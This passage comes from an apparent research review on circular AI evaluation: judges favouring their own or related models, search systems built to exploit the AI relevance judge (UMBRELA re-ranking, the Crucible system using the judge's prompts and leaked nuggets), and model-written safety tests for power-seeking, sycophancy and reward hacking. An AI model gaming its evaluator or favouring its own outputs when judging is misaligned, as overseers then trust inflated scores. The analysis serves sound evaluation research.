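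This matters for alignment because language models often supply preferences between answers rather than example answers to imitate. The DPO result suggests that training on a judge's choices transfers less of its preferences than training on its writing. However, the result comes from a single round of training, and a system that trains for longer against the same judge has more opportunity to learn its preferences.

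Developers also tend to mix data from several sources. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's data with human-written answers or with answers from various other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the teacher. Leakage grew with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

### What the students pick up

Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise their own influence on a student, which might explain why they favour it. They told each judge to identify answers from a model trained on its data. Given two answers to choose from, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and LLaMA 29.8%, so none did much better than guessing. The teachers had still left clear traces in their students' answers, since a small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

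To find out which traces mattered, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers without changing their content. Each rewrite removed the style, the formatting or the wording. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available as a judge, so they used Gemini 2.0 instead.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
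| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Rewriting the answers to remove style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini but cut it by less than a quarter between LLaMA and Gemini. Since the rewriting was meant to preserve the content, at least part of the judges' preference was for how the answers were written. The rest may remain because the rewriting left some style in place, or because the judges also agreed with their students about substance, such as which points an answer should cover. No human readers checked whether the rewritten answers were equally good.

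Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. It was also lower when the judges' explanations focused on completeness than when they focused on fairness and responsibility. This is discouraging for alignment, because most of the qualities researchers want to measure are more like fairness than arithmetic.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Li and colleagues tested remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 judged pairs that included answers from related models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chooses the related answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects it. For example, if GPT-4 wrongly chooses the related answer in 30% of the cases where people preferred the other one, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the cases where people preferred it, the error bias is 18 points.

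| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall correction to the judge's choices | 20.7 |
| A separate correction for each kind of comparison | 7.3 |

The successful remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the judge's bias on similar held-out comparisons and then corrects for it. This requires extra data for every kind of comparison. The remedies that took less effort did little or nothing. Paraphrasing's failure is surprising because rewriting had reduced leakage in the earlier test, but the two tests used different judges, students and measures.

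These results include the human reference that the main experiment lacks, but they do not isolate leakage. The paper's main text says the related answers were written by GPT-4's students, but its appendix says each pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from a student. If the appendix is right, the test measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers. The test also had no unrelated judge for comparison, so part of the 17.8 could come from a preference that all AI judges share, such as one for long answers.

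Two public leaderboards provide a little evidence from outside the laboratory. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, while LMArena ranks models by people's votes. GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher. Differences this small, for four models, could easily have other causes.

### Self-preference and the question of quality

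Preference leakage is an indirect form of self-preference, which researchers had documented earlier. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those written by other models or people. All three tended to favour their own.

The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so its evidence came from disagreement between judges, as in the leakage score. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 over GPT-4's. If the judges agreed, the two figures would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. At least one judge must be favouring itself, though the figures don't show which.

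Panickssery and colleagues thought that the models might prefer their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and self-preference rose in proportion to recognition. In another test on one of the two news collections, the researchers swapped the author labels on the summaries, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured the summary labelled as their own. Recognition may well increase self-preference, but Li and colleagues' results show that a judge can favour answers from a related model without recognising them.

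The obvious objection is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming problems, which have correct answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The paper then looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

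When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer in mathematics, it was the correct one about 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. In the other two subjects, it was correct 81% to 89% of the time. Most of their self-preference was therefore legitimate. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

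These findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 such cases and always chooses it. In the other five, it chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or 4.3 times on average. It therefore chooses its own answer 99.3 times on average and is right in 95 of them, or 95.7%. Its verdicts are reliable overall, but it is nearly useless for finding its own mistakes, which is what a safety researcher needs when using a model to check its own work.

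### Separating bias from quality with human ratings

Most alignment questions have no answer key, so a control for quality has to rely on human ratings. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained people rated each one on six qualities, including helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The nine models then rated all the answers as well. Leaving out some constants, the statistical model is

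judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self-bias + family bias

Leniency measures how generously the judge scores all answers, and b measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. Self-bias is added only when the judge wrote the answer, and family bias only when another model from its family did. For example, if b is 0.8, self-bias is 0.25 and leniency is zero, the judge gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.4 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

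GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both overrated their own answers by this measure. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that belonging to the same family can affect a judge's ratings even when a different model wrote the answer.

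The remaining self-bias was small, comparable to a score difference of about 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. It could still change a ranking, because strong models differ by about that much on such a scale. The bias persisted after several checks, including controlling for answer length and replacing the human ratings with those of judges from an unrelated family.

Imprecise human ratings could explain part of the remaining difference. If a model's answers really are 0.04 better than its rivals' but the human ratings show only half of that difference, even a perfectly fair judge would seem to overrate its own answers by 0.02. The raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers were good, so raters would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues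 acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates.

### A baseline for judges that cannot solve the problem

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) raises a different objection. A judge that got a question wrong may not understand it well enough to recognise the right answer. It might then choose any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

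As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 54% chance of being better than a correct one, and gives the other model's wrong answer a 34% chance. Then 34 points are due to poor judgment, and only the remaining 20 count as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. The table shows some of the results.

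| Judge | Task | Preference for own inferior answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Translation | 31.0% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
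| GPT-3.5 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 46.8% | −22.2 points |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the tests lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues had found in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed. Both models were less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

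The average understates the remaining bias for some judges, because it counts a preference that turned negative as a reduction of more than 100%. The remaining bias was concentrated in larger models. On factual questions, it rose steadily through the Qwen family, from 2.8 points for the smallest model to 19.3 for the largest. Researchers usually choose the strongest judge they can afford, so they are more likely to choose one that favours itself. However, the estimates for strong models are imprecise because these models make few mistakes. The result for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, for example, is based on 20 wrong answers.

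The control also has weaknesses. If the other model belongs to the judge's family, the comparison subtracts any family bias along with the judge's confusion, which removes some of the circularity it should detect. For tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which answer was worse. GPT-5 did this for the summaries, so it was a related judge of those that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote.

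The two studies also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned first, and least often if they were models trained to reason at length. With the new control, step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results and sometimes increased the bias of Qwen judges. Reasoning may mostly help a judge understand the question, which would reduce the errors that the control already sets aside.

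### Null and reverse results

Some evaluations have looked for favouritism and not found it. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a text simulation in which eight models played criminals planning thefts, kidnappings and prison breaks. Four judges estimated how likely each action was to succeed. The researchers calculated how generous each judge was to each player compared with the other three judges, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency.

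The one judge that scored its own model was 0.8 percentage points less generous than the others. In the four pairs from the same company, the judges ranged from 2.1 points less generous to 4.6 points more. All five results fall within the range for the 27 unrelated pairs, from 6.5 points less generous to 5.1 points more. The test would have revealed a bias of 20 points, as in the Gemini and GPT-4o experiment, but could have missed a bias of 3 or 4 points. The task may also matter. Style matters less in judging whether a guard would notice an open door than in judging whether an essay is good, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers.

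An audit of Google's models suggests the opposite of self-preference. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. After adjusting for prompt type and the instructions given to the models, Keough found that the judge rated its own generation of models 0.057 points more sycophantic than the other generations.

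That figure is weak evidence because it doesn't control for how sycophantic the responses really were. Without the adjustment, the judge's generation averaged 1.48, between 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 and 1.83 for Gemini 2.5. A comparison with DeepSeek V3, an outside judge, is more informative. Gemini's scores were 0.34 points higher than DeepSeek's on 582 responses. In the one batch that covered all three generations, the differences were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points, so Gemini was about equally strict with its own generation and the older ones.

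Keough also compared the judge with human raters, who gave scores 0.45 points lower on average. But there were only five raters, including Keough and three family members, and they rated 73 responses. The judge was one of the eight models tested, and it received the best score. Keough kept no record of which model judged each response, although the software could switch to another Gemini model when it reached a usage limit.

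The audit is good evidence that a related judge need not be lenient. It can't rule out family bias, because a judge that is strict overall could still be less strict with related models. Testing for that would require responses from other companies' models, but every response in the audit came from Gemini.

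## Human re-scoring of systems that contain their own judge

Most of the training experiments had few or no human ratings, so they could show that two judges disagreed but not which one was wrong. Search engine research has a regular supply of human ratings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams search the same collection of documents for the same queries. Each team submits runs, which are ranked lists of passages for every query, and NIST's assessors grade how relevant the passages are.

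Human re-scoring gives unusually clean evidence of circularity. A run is a fixed list of passages, so researchers can score it once with human grades and once with an AI judge's grades, and any difference in the score comes from the grades. Each grade applies to a query and a passage, regardless of which system found the passage, so researchers can also reorder a list and score it again without collecting new grades. The usual score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), adds up the grades of the passages in a list, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides by the total for the best possible list, so a perfect list scores 1.

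### Re-ranking with the judge

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) is an open-source version of the AI judge that Microsoft uses for its Bing search engine. It prompts GPT-4o to consider what the searcher probably wants and how trustworthy a passage is, and then to grade the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. TREC used UMBRELA in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes answers from passages retrieved by a search system. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries, and NIST's assessors independently graded passages for 27 of them.

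Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated every team using UMBRELA as the last step of its search system. They sorted each list by UMBRELA's grades, kept the original order where grades were equal, and scored the new lists with the same grades. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

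The high scores follow almost automatically from the procedure. A list sorted by UMBRELA's grades is already in the best possible order when judged by those same grades, so it scores below 1 only if the run left out other passages that UMBRELA graded highly.

Re-ranking also improved the runs under human grades, so a real improvement and an inflated score can occur together. Suppose re-ranking raises a run's score from 0.60 to 0.70 with human grades and from 0.65 to 0.96 with UMBRELA's. Of the 0.31 gain under UMBRELA, 0.10 is real and 0.21 comes from using the same grades to re-rank the run and to score it. A developer who saw only UMBRELA's scores would be right to adopt the re-ranker, but would think the gain was about three times its real size.

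The simulation also changed the order of the runs. The table compares UMBRELA's ranking with the human one, leaving out the 15 weakest of 75 runs.

| | Original runs | Re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a different order, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's τ, top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Kendall's τ, top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Disagreement more than doubled, but circularity may not explain all of the increase. Sorting every list by the same grades makes the lists more alike, and the twelve highest-scoring runs were within 0.04 of each other on human grades. When runs are that close, even an unrelated judge would put more pairs in the wrong order. The human grades covered only 27 queries, and the analysis has no error bars. Among the top 20 runs, UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about 24% of pairs before re-ranking and 28% afterwards. Scoring the re-ranked lists with a different AI judge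 would show how much of the disagreement comes from using UMBRELA twice.

The simulation is also a worst case, because the grades used for sorting and scoring were identical. But a run that Clarke's team entered in the competition shows that a system can gain an advantage without using the scoring grades themselves. To exploit UMBRELA, the team had GPT-4o grade passages with a different prompt and then compare the best ones in pairs. This run came fifth with UMBRELA's grades and 28th with human ones. The team also re-ranked the organisers' baseline run with another AI prompt, and in that case UMBRELA was about right. The run rose from ninth place to fourth with human grades and from seventh to third with UMBRELA's.

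### A system that knows the evaluation

Researchers often evaluate longer reports using nuggets, which are short questions that a good report should answer, paired with their correct answers. Auto-ARGUE, an AI judge, checks whether each sentence of a report covers a nugget and whether the cited document supports the sentence. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much a system could gain from knowing parts of this evaluation. They used 19 report requests from TREC for which people had written the nuggets without help from a language model.

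The Crucible system generates its own nuggets for a request, looks for matching sentences in the documents it retrieves, and assembles them into a report with citations. Crucible and the judge both run on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how Auto-ARGUE's scores changed with the information available to the system.

| What the system knew | Result |
|---|---|
| The evaluation's framework and measures | Scores 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, a similar system designed for another evaluation |
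| The judge's prompts, which it used to discard sentences likely to fail | Citation support up by 18% to 33% |
| The human-written nuggets | Share of nuggets covered up by 44% to 59% |
| Both the prompts and the nuggets | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

The comparison with GINGER is the weakest evidence because the two systems differ in many other ways. The prompts had a clearer effect, but discarding sentences usually also reduced the share of nuggets covered.

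Giving Crucible the human-written nuggets resembles leaking an answer key. Dietz, Li and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen without a leak if a language model can guess the nuggets. Crucible did guess one, the question of how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing should be easier when a language model drafts the nuggets and people only edit them. However, the figures of 0.97 to 0.99 assume that the system guesses every nugget, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

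These scores also lack a proper human comparison. The researchers compared two reports on one request and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, although one of them found the citations in the filtered report more faithful. Their entries to TREC 2025 provide better evidence. In one track, discarding poorly supported sentences raised the AI judge's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, human assessors gave the team's methods scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the gap between the AI and human scores isn't an exact measure of inflation. But the human scores varied by 0.21 between methods, while the AI judge put all the filtered methods near the maximum and within 0.02 of each other.

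### Does a judge's validation expire?

Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that evidence for an AI judge's reliability goes out of date. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its rankings with human ones on the systems that exist at the time. Developers then find that their systems improve when they use the judge as a component. As more systems include the judge, its scores depend less on quality and more on how closely a system follows the judge. The original validation doesn't cover these systems, so a worse system may rank first and companies may deploy it.

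Evaluators could respond by using several judges, varying the prompts or hiding the labels. Dietz replies that developers can build the same measures into their systems, but can't build in human judgment in the same way. They can train a model to imitate past human judgments, as they do with reward models, but new human ratings can still reveal where the imitation fails. Dietz therefore wants people to provide new ratings of current systems in every round of evaluation. TREC Auto-Judge, a track for testing AI judges, is designed to use such ratings.

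Validating a judge only on old systems is one of fourteen failures that Dietz and colleagues list in their earlier paper on search evaluation. They suggest a way to measure each failure and a safeguard against it.

| Where the failure arises | Failures |
|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge's signal leaks into the system; the same judge ranks and scores; the judge prefers its own model's text; all judges think alike |
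| Validating the judge | Rankings agree but individual grades don't; the validation covers only old systems; the judge's model changes over time |
| Building systems | A model has seen the test; repeated training on AI output degrades a model; a system is tuned to one measure; someone manipulates documents to fool the judge |
| Human checking | People approve AI grades without scrutiny; the reasons for a grade are unclear; a language model can guess what the evaluators kept secret |

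Human checking helps with most of the failures, but people who see an AI grade first tend to agree with it. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong grades to find out whether assessors notice them. Their paper lists what can go wrong but does not measure how often it does, and its only new measurement is the UMBRELA re-ranking analysis.

### The case for AI relevance judgments

UMBRELA's developers drew a more optimistic conclusion from the 2024 competition, that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for comparing systems. Their paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), reports a τ of 0.89 between UMBRELA's ranking of 77 runs and the human ranking. They also tested two ways to reduce assessors' work, by having them correct UMBRELA's grades or grade only the passages it had not rejected. Neither produced rankings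 noticeably closer to those from fully human grading than UMBRELA did alone.

Human grades contain errors too. For a query about high cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA had graded as irrelevant. No second assessor graded the same queries, so the study can't show whether UMBRELA's grades differed from human grades more than two assessors' grades would have differed from each other.

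Clarke and Dietz broadly reproduced the high correlation, but they object that it is partly due to weak runs, which are easy to tell apart, and that few of the runs contained an AI judge. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had also advised against replacing human assessors, despite finding a τ of 0.86 in an older competition. The optimistic result can therefore be correct for the systems of 2024 without showing whether UMBRELA would work on later ones.

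*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, with human and AI scores for 46 runs on 22 queries. Many of these runs used language models to search or re-rank, and the AI grades came from a panel of five models. The best run scored 0.693 with human grades and 0.676 with AI grades, and nearly all the others also scored slightly lower with AI grades. The panel included a Qwen3 model, but the organisers' own run, which used a re-ranker built on Qwen3, came seventh with both human and AI grades. Another run, "qwen_splade", did rise from fifth place with human grades to third with AI grades, but a single run could do so by chance.

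These results show no general inflation a year after Clarke and Dietz's warning. They don't refute Dietz's argument, because the runs came before the grades and so couldn't have been sorted by them. Human and AI grades disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs among the top ten runs, compared with 14 in the UMBRELA simulation. Disagreement about the best systems is therefore common even without circularity. Scores near 1 appeared only when the system and the evaluation used the same grades.

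*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) supports Dietz more directly. In its experiment, eight re-rankers from three families scored nine search systems. One system used the search formula BM25 alone, and the other eight used BM25 followed by one of the re-rankers. Judges tended to give the highest scores to systems that used the same re-ranker or another from its family. For example, the smaller RankLLaMA model ranked its own system first and the larger model's second, while the larger model reversed the order.

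Some of these judges ranked other teams' systems much as people did. Rank1-14B's ranking of the runs from a 2022 competition had a τ of up to 0.937 against the human ranking, higher than UMBRELA's 0.905. A judge can therefore closely match human rankings of existing systems and still favour a system that contains it.

The experiment also shows how human grades from past competitions can be unfair to new systems. On the 2021 data, assessors had graded 97% of the top-ten passages from the smaller RankLLaMA model but only 76% of those from Rank1-7B. Scoring normally treats an ungraded passage as irrelevant, so Rank1's scores are probably too low.

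### From search to alignment

Reward models and AI judges have the same double role in alignment, because developers use them to both train and grade assistants. Suppose a developer has a chatbot write 16 replies to each question, uses a reward model to choose the best, and reports the rise in the reward model's average score. The score will almost certainly rise, as it did for the re-ranked runs. People may also prefer the chosen replies, but the score doesn't show by how much.

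Dietz and colleagues describe a similar problem at Valence, a company with an AI coach for employees. Valence found that its AI judge rated the coach's effectiveness higher than people did. The company now uses different models to write and score the coaching, and calibrates the scores against human labels. It sees promise in using the judge as a reward model, but warns that the coach might then learn to satisfy the judge's rules of thumb instead of helping people.

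Training a chatbot against a judge could inflate scores in ways that re-ranking cannot, because the chatbot can learn to write new text that the judge overrates, while a re-ranker only reorders existing passages. But a developer who trains with one reward model and tests with an unrelated judge avoids the exact overlap in the UMBRELA simulation.

Relevance is also easier to check than good values. An assessor can usually read a passage and decide whether it answers the query. Whether an assistant has good values depends partly on what it does in situations no rater sees, and a rater who reads only its replies may reward flattery. Human re-scoring would also cost more for a chatbot, because every new reply needs a new rating, while NIST's grades remain usable when the same passages are ranked in a different order.

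## Test questions written by language models

When a language model writes the test questions, an evaluation can be circular even if people score every answer.

### How a model writes a test

The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. It includes 24,500 multiple-choice questions about 16 traits that might make an advanced AI dangerous, such as a desire for power. Language models wrote roughly two-thirds of the questions, and people wrote the rest.

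*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 post that re-examines this set, describes how the questions were made. The Anthropic researchers gave a language model a few example questions and a short description of the trait, in this case seeking more power or control than a task requires. The model then wrote new questions, one per request. In a separate request, a model decided which answer showed the trait, and these decisions became the answer key. Crowd workers spot-checked the results. An AI's score is the share of its answers that show the trait. For example, one power-seeking question asks whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help, and saying yes counts as power-seeking.

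The post also presents an updated procedure, in which a program requests 40 questions at a time and varies the instructions, for example by asking for questions set in a particular profession or historical period. A model from another company grades each question from 1 to 10, and the program discards those that score below 7.

Newer tools write whole scenarios. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour. A language model expands the description, invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, plays the user and simulates any software involved. A judge then scores each conversation. In Bloom's four published benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 did all of this, including the judging, and the 16 models tested included other Claude models.

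### The description becomes the definition

Bloom's benchmark for "delusional sycophancy" tests whether a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, such as a belief in telepathy with a pet. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a related Anthropic tool, and defined sycophancy as supporting a bad code change when the user insists on it. They also ran an older test that follows a model's answer with "Are you sure?" The test's original scoring looks for apologetic language, so they added a judge to check whether the answer had changed.

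A chatbot that apologises but keeps its answer, refuses the bad code and encourages the telepath is sycophantic by two of these four measures. Each measure is reasonable, but a developer who reports that "sycophancy fell by half" has shown this for only one of them.

Even a precise description leaves a lot for the model to fill in. Gupta and colleagues gave several models the same definition and had them write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

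Slater and colleagues found that an auditor's reading material can affect audit scores more than the difference between two models does. They studied reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks, and ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, tested model and reading material. When the auditor could read records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairs of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Reading only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same rise. When the auditor could browse an unrelated codebase instead, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair.

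Some of the rise may be a real improvement in the audit, since a better-informed auditor could find misbehaviour that was already there. But the rise disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently. The auditor may therefore have learned from the abstract which version of the behaviour to look for. Neither kind of reading material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

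Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models that they had instructed to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. In the tenth case, the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one. However, they used the same description to tell each model how to behave and to tell Bloom what to look for, so this check could not expose a poor description. They also labelled 40 conversations by hand, and Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels. This supports the scoring but doesn't show whether the scenarios were the right ones.

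### Comparisons with human-written questions

The 2022 set allows a direct comparison because people and models wrote questions about the same 16 traits. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports that the share of answers showing the trait differed between the two kinds of question by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

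That last figure may be wrong. The post reports that the answer key for power-seeking was inverted but doesn't specify whether the 88% accounts for this. If it doesn't, the correct figure is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13 and changes direction.

The human-written and model-written questions also differed in wording and format. A simple classifier could tell them apart 99% of the time from numerical summaries of their meaning, although the researchers found this hard to do by reading them. A language model asked to describe the differences listed formality, readability and choice of topics. The human-written questions always ended with a cue for a one-letter answer and had up to eight options, while the model-written ones never had the cue and always had two options. These format differences may explain part of the gap in scores.

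When the researchers had a newer model write questions on topics taken from the human-written set, the gap fell to 2 or 3 points. This suggests that the choice of topics matters a great deal, though the newer model may also have written better questions. The researchers left these topics out of their final set because they did not regard the human-written questions as a gold standard. An AI judge had given those questions an average quality score of 7.2, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. The researchers' own new questions also averaged 8.1. Discarding the low-scoring questions raised that average to 8.5, but an increase was guaranteed because the same judge's scores determined which questions were discarded.

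*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which tests models that handle both images and text, found that its AI-written and human-written items ranked the models' safety consistently, although the AI-written items were easier and gave higher safety scores even after people had checked them. A developer choosing the safest of several models could have used the AI-written items almost as well, but one who needed to know whether a model was safe enough would have overestimated its safety.

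Rankings of similar models are less reliable. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure how much four Claude models favoured themselves when they were meant to be neutral judges, and repeated the measurement with different settings. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement among them. It was 0.66 when they changed the number of example conversations, but only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under nearly every setting, while the ranks of the other three changed.

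### Separating the questions from the judge

A model that both writes the questions and scores the answers could favour itself in each role. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in several languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English, and the researchers ranked the three translations of each text.

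Claude's average place was 1.12 when it wrote the texts and judged the translations. Its average place was 1.56 in Gemini's test and 1.78 in GPT-4.1's. The mean of those two is 1.67, which is 0.55 places worse than in its own test, and this difference is its self-bias. The table shows the self-bias of all three models, with each role measured separately. In the first row, an independent scoring program judged the translations, and in the second, people wrote the texts.

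| What the model supplied | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judging only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Texts and judging | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each model ranked itself first in its own test. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since models showed more bias when they both supplied the texts and judged than when they only supplied the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they only judged. The results aren't strictly comparable because the human-written texts were different, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's own texts make its judging more biased.

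The size of the bias is also uncertain, because it is measured against the other two models' rankings rather than people's. Those models' tests also favour the models that wrote them, which lowers Claude's ranking on those tests and makes Claude's bias towards itself look larger than it is.

The texts seem to help the model that wrote them partly because they are repetitive. About 22% of Gemini's texts kept repeating a phrase, and one Aymara text repeated the same word dozens of times. Gemini turned that text into a clean English sentence about mobile phones, and in general it was better than its rivals at repairing its own broken texts. The bias from the texts alone was smaller with the 50 most varied texts of each 200 than with the 50 most repetitive. It fell from 0.24 to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

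Most alignment tests are in English, where models write more varied text. Self-bias was small, at most 0.15 places, for translation from English into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge open-ended chatbot questions. GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.21 places in both English and Korean, almost as much as the 0.22 it showed in Bemba. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1.

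### Wrong answer keys and Silencer

A few months earlier, *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had measured self-bias against human-written tests. It divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of models, giving a relative score that adjusts for the test's difficulty. If a model scores 66% on its own test and the average is 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it scores exactly the average on a human-written test, its relative score there is 1.00, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

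To find the cause of the bias, the researchers changed one element at a time. When a model only reworded the human-written mathematics questions, its bias was 0.021. When it chose the questions but another model reworded them and supplied the answers, the bias was 0.025. When it only supplied the answer key for human-written questions, the bias was 0.092. Suppose a model gets 12 for a problem whose answer is 14. If it writes 12 in the key and later gives the same answer on the test, it is marked right and a model that answers 14 is marked wrong.

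Safety questions could contain the same error, and it would be harder to spot. A model that mistakes flattery for kindness could mark the flattering reply as the good one when writing a question, and then choose that reply when tested.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Silencer, has several models build a test together. The models share lists of topics, reword each other's questions and revise their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. Silencer then pools the questions, taking fewer from any model whose own test ranks the models differently from the pooled test. The table shows the effect in mathematics.

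| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the test | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics, rewording and revised keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| The same, with questions pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| The same, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

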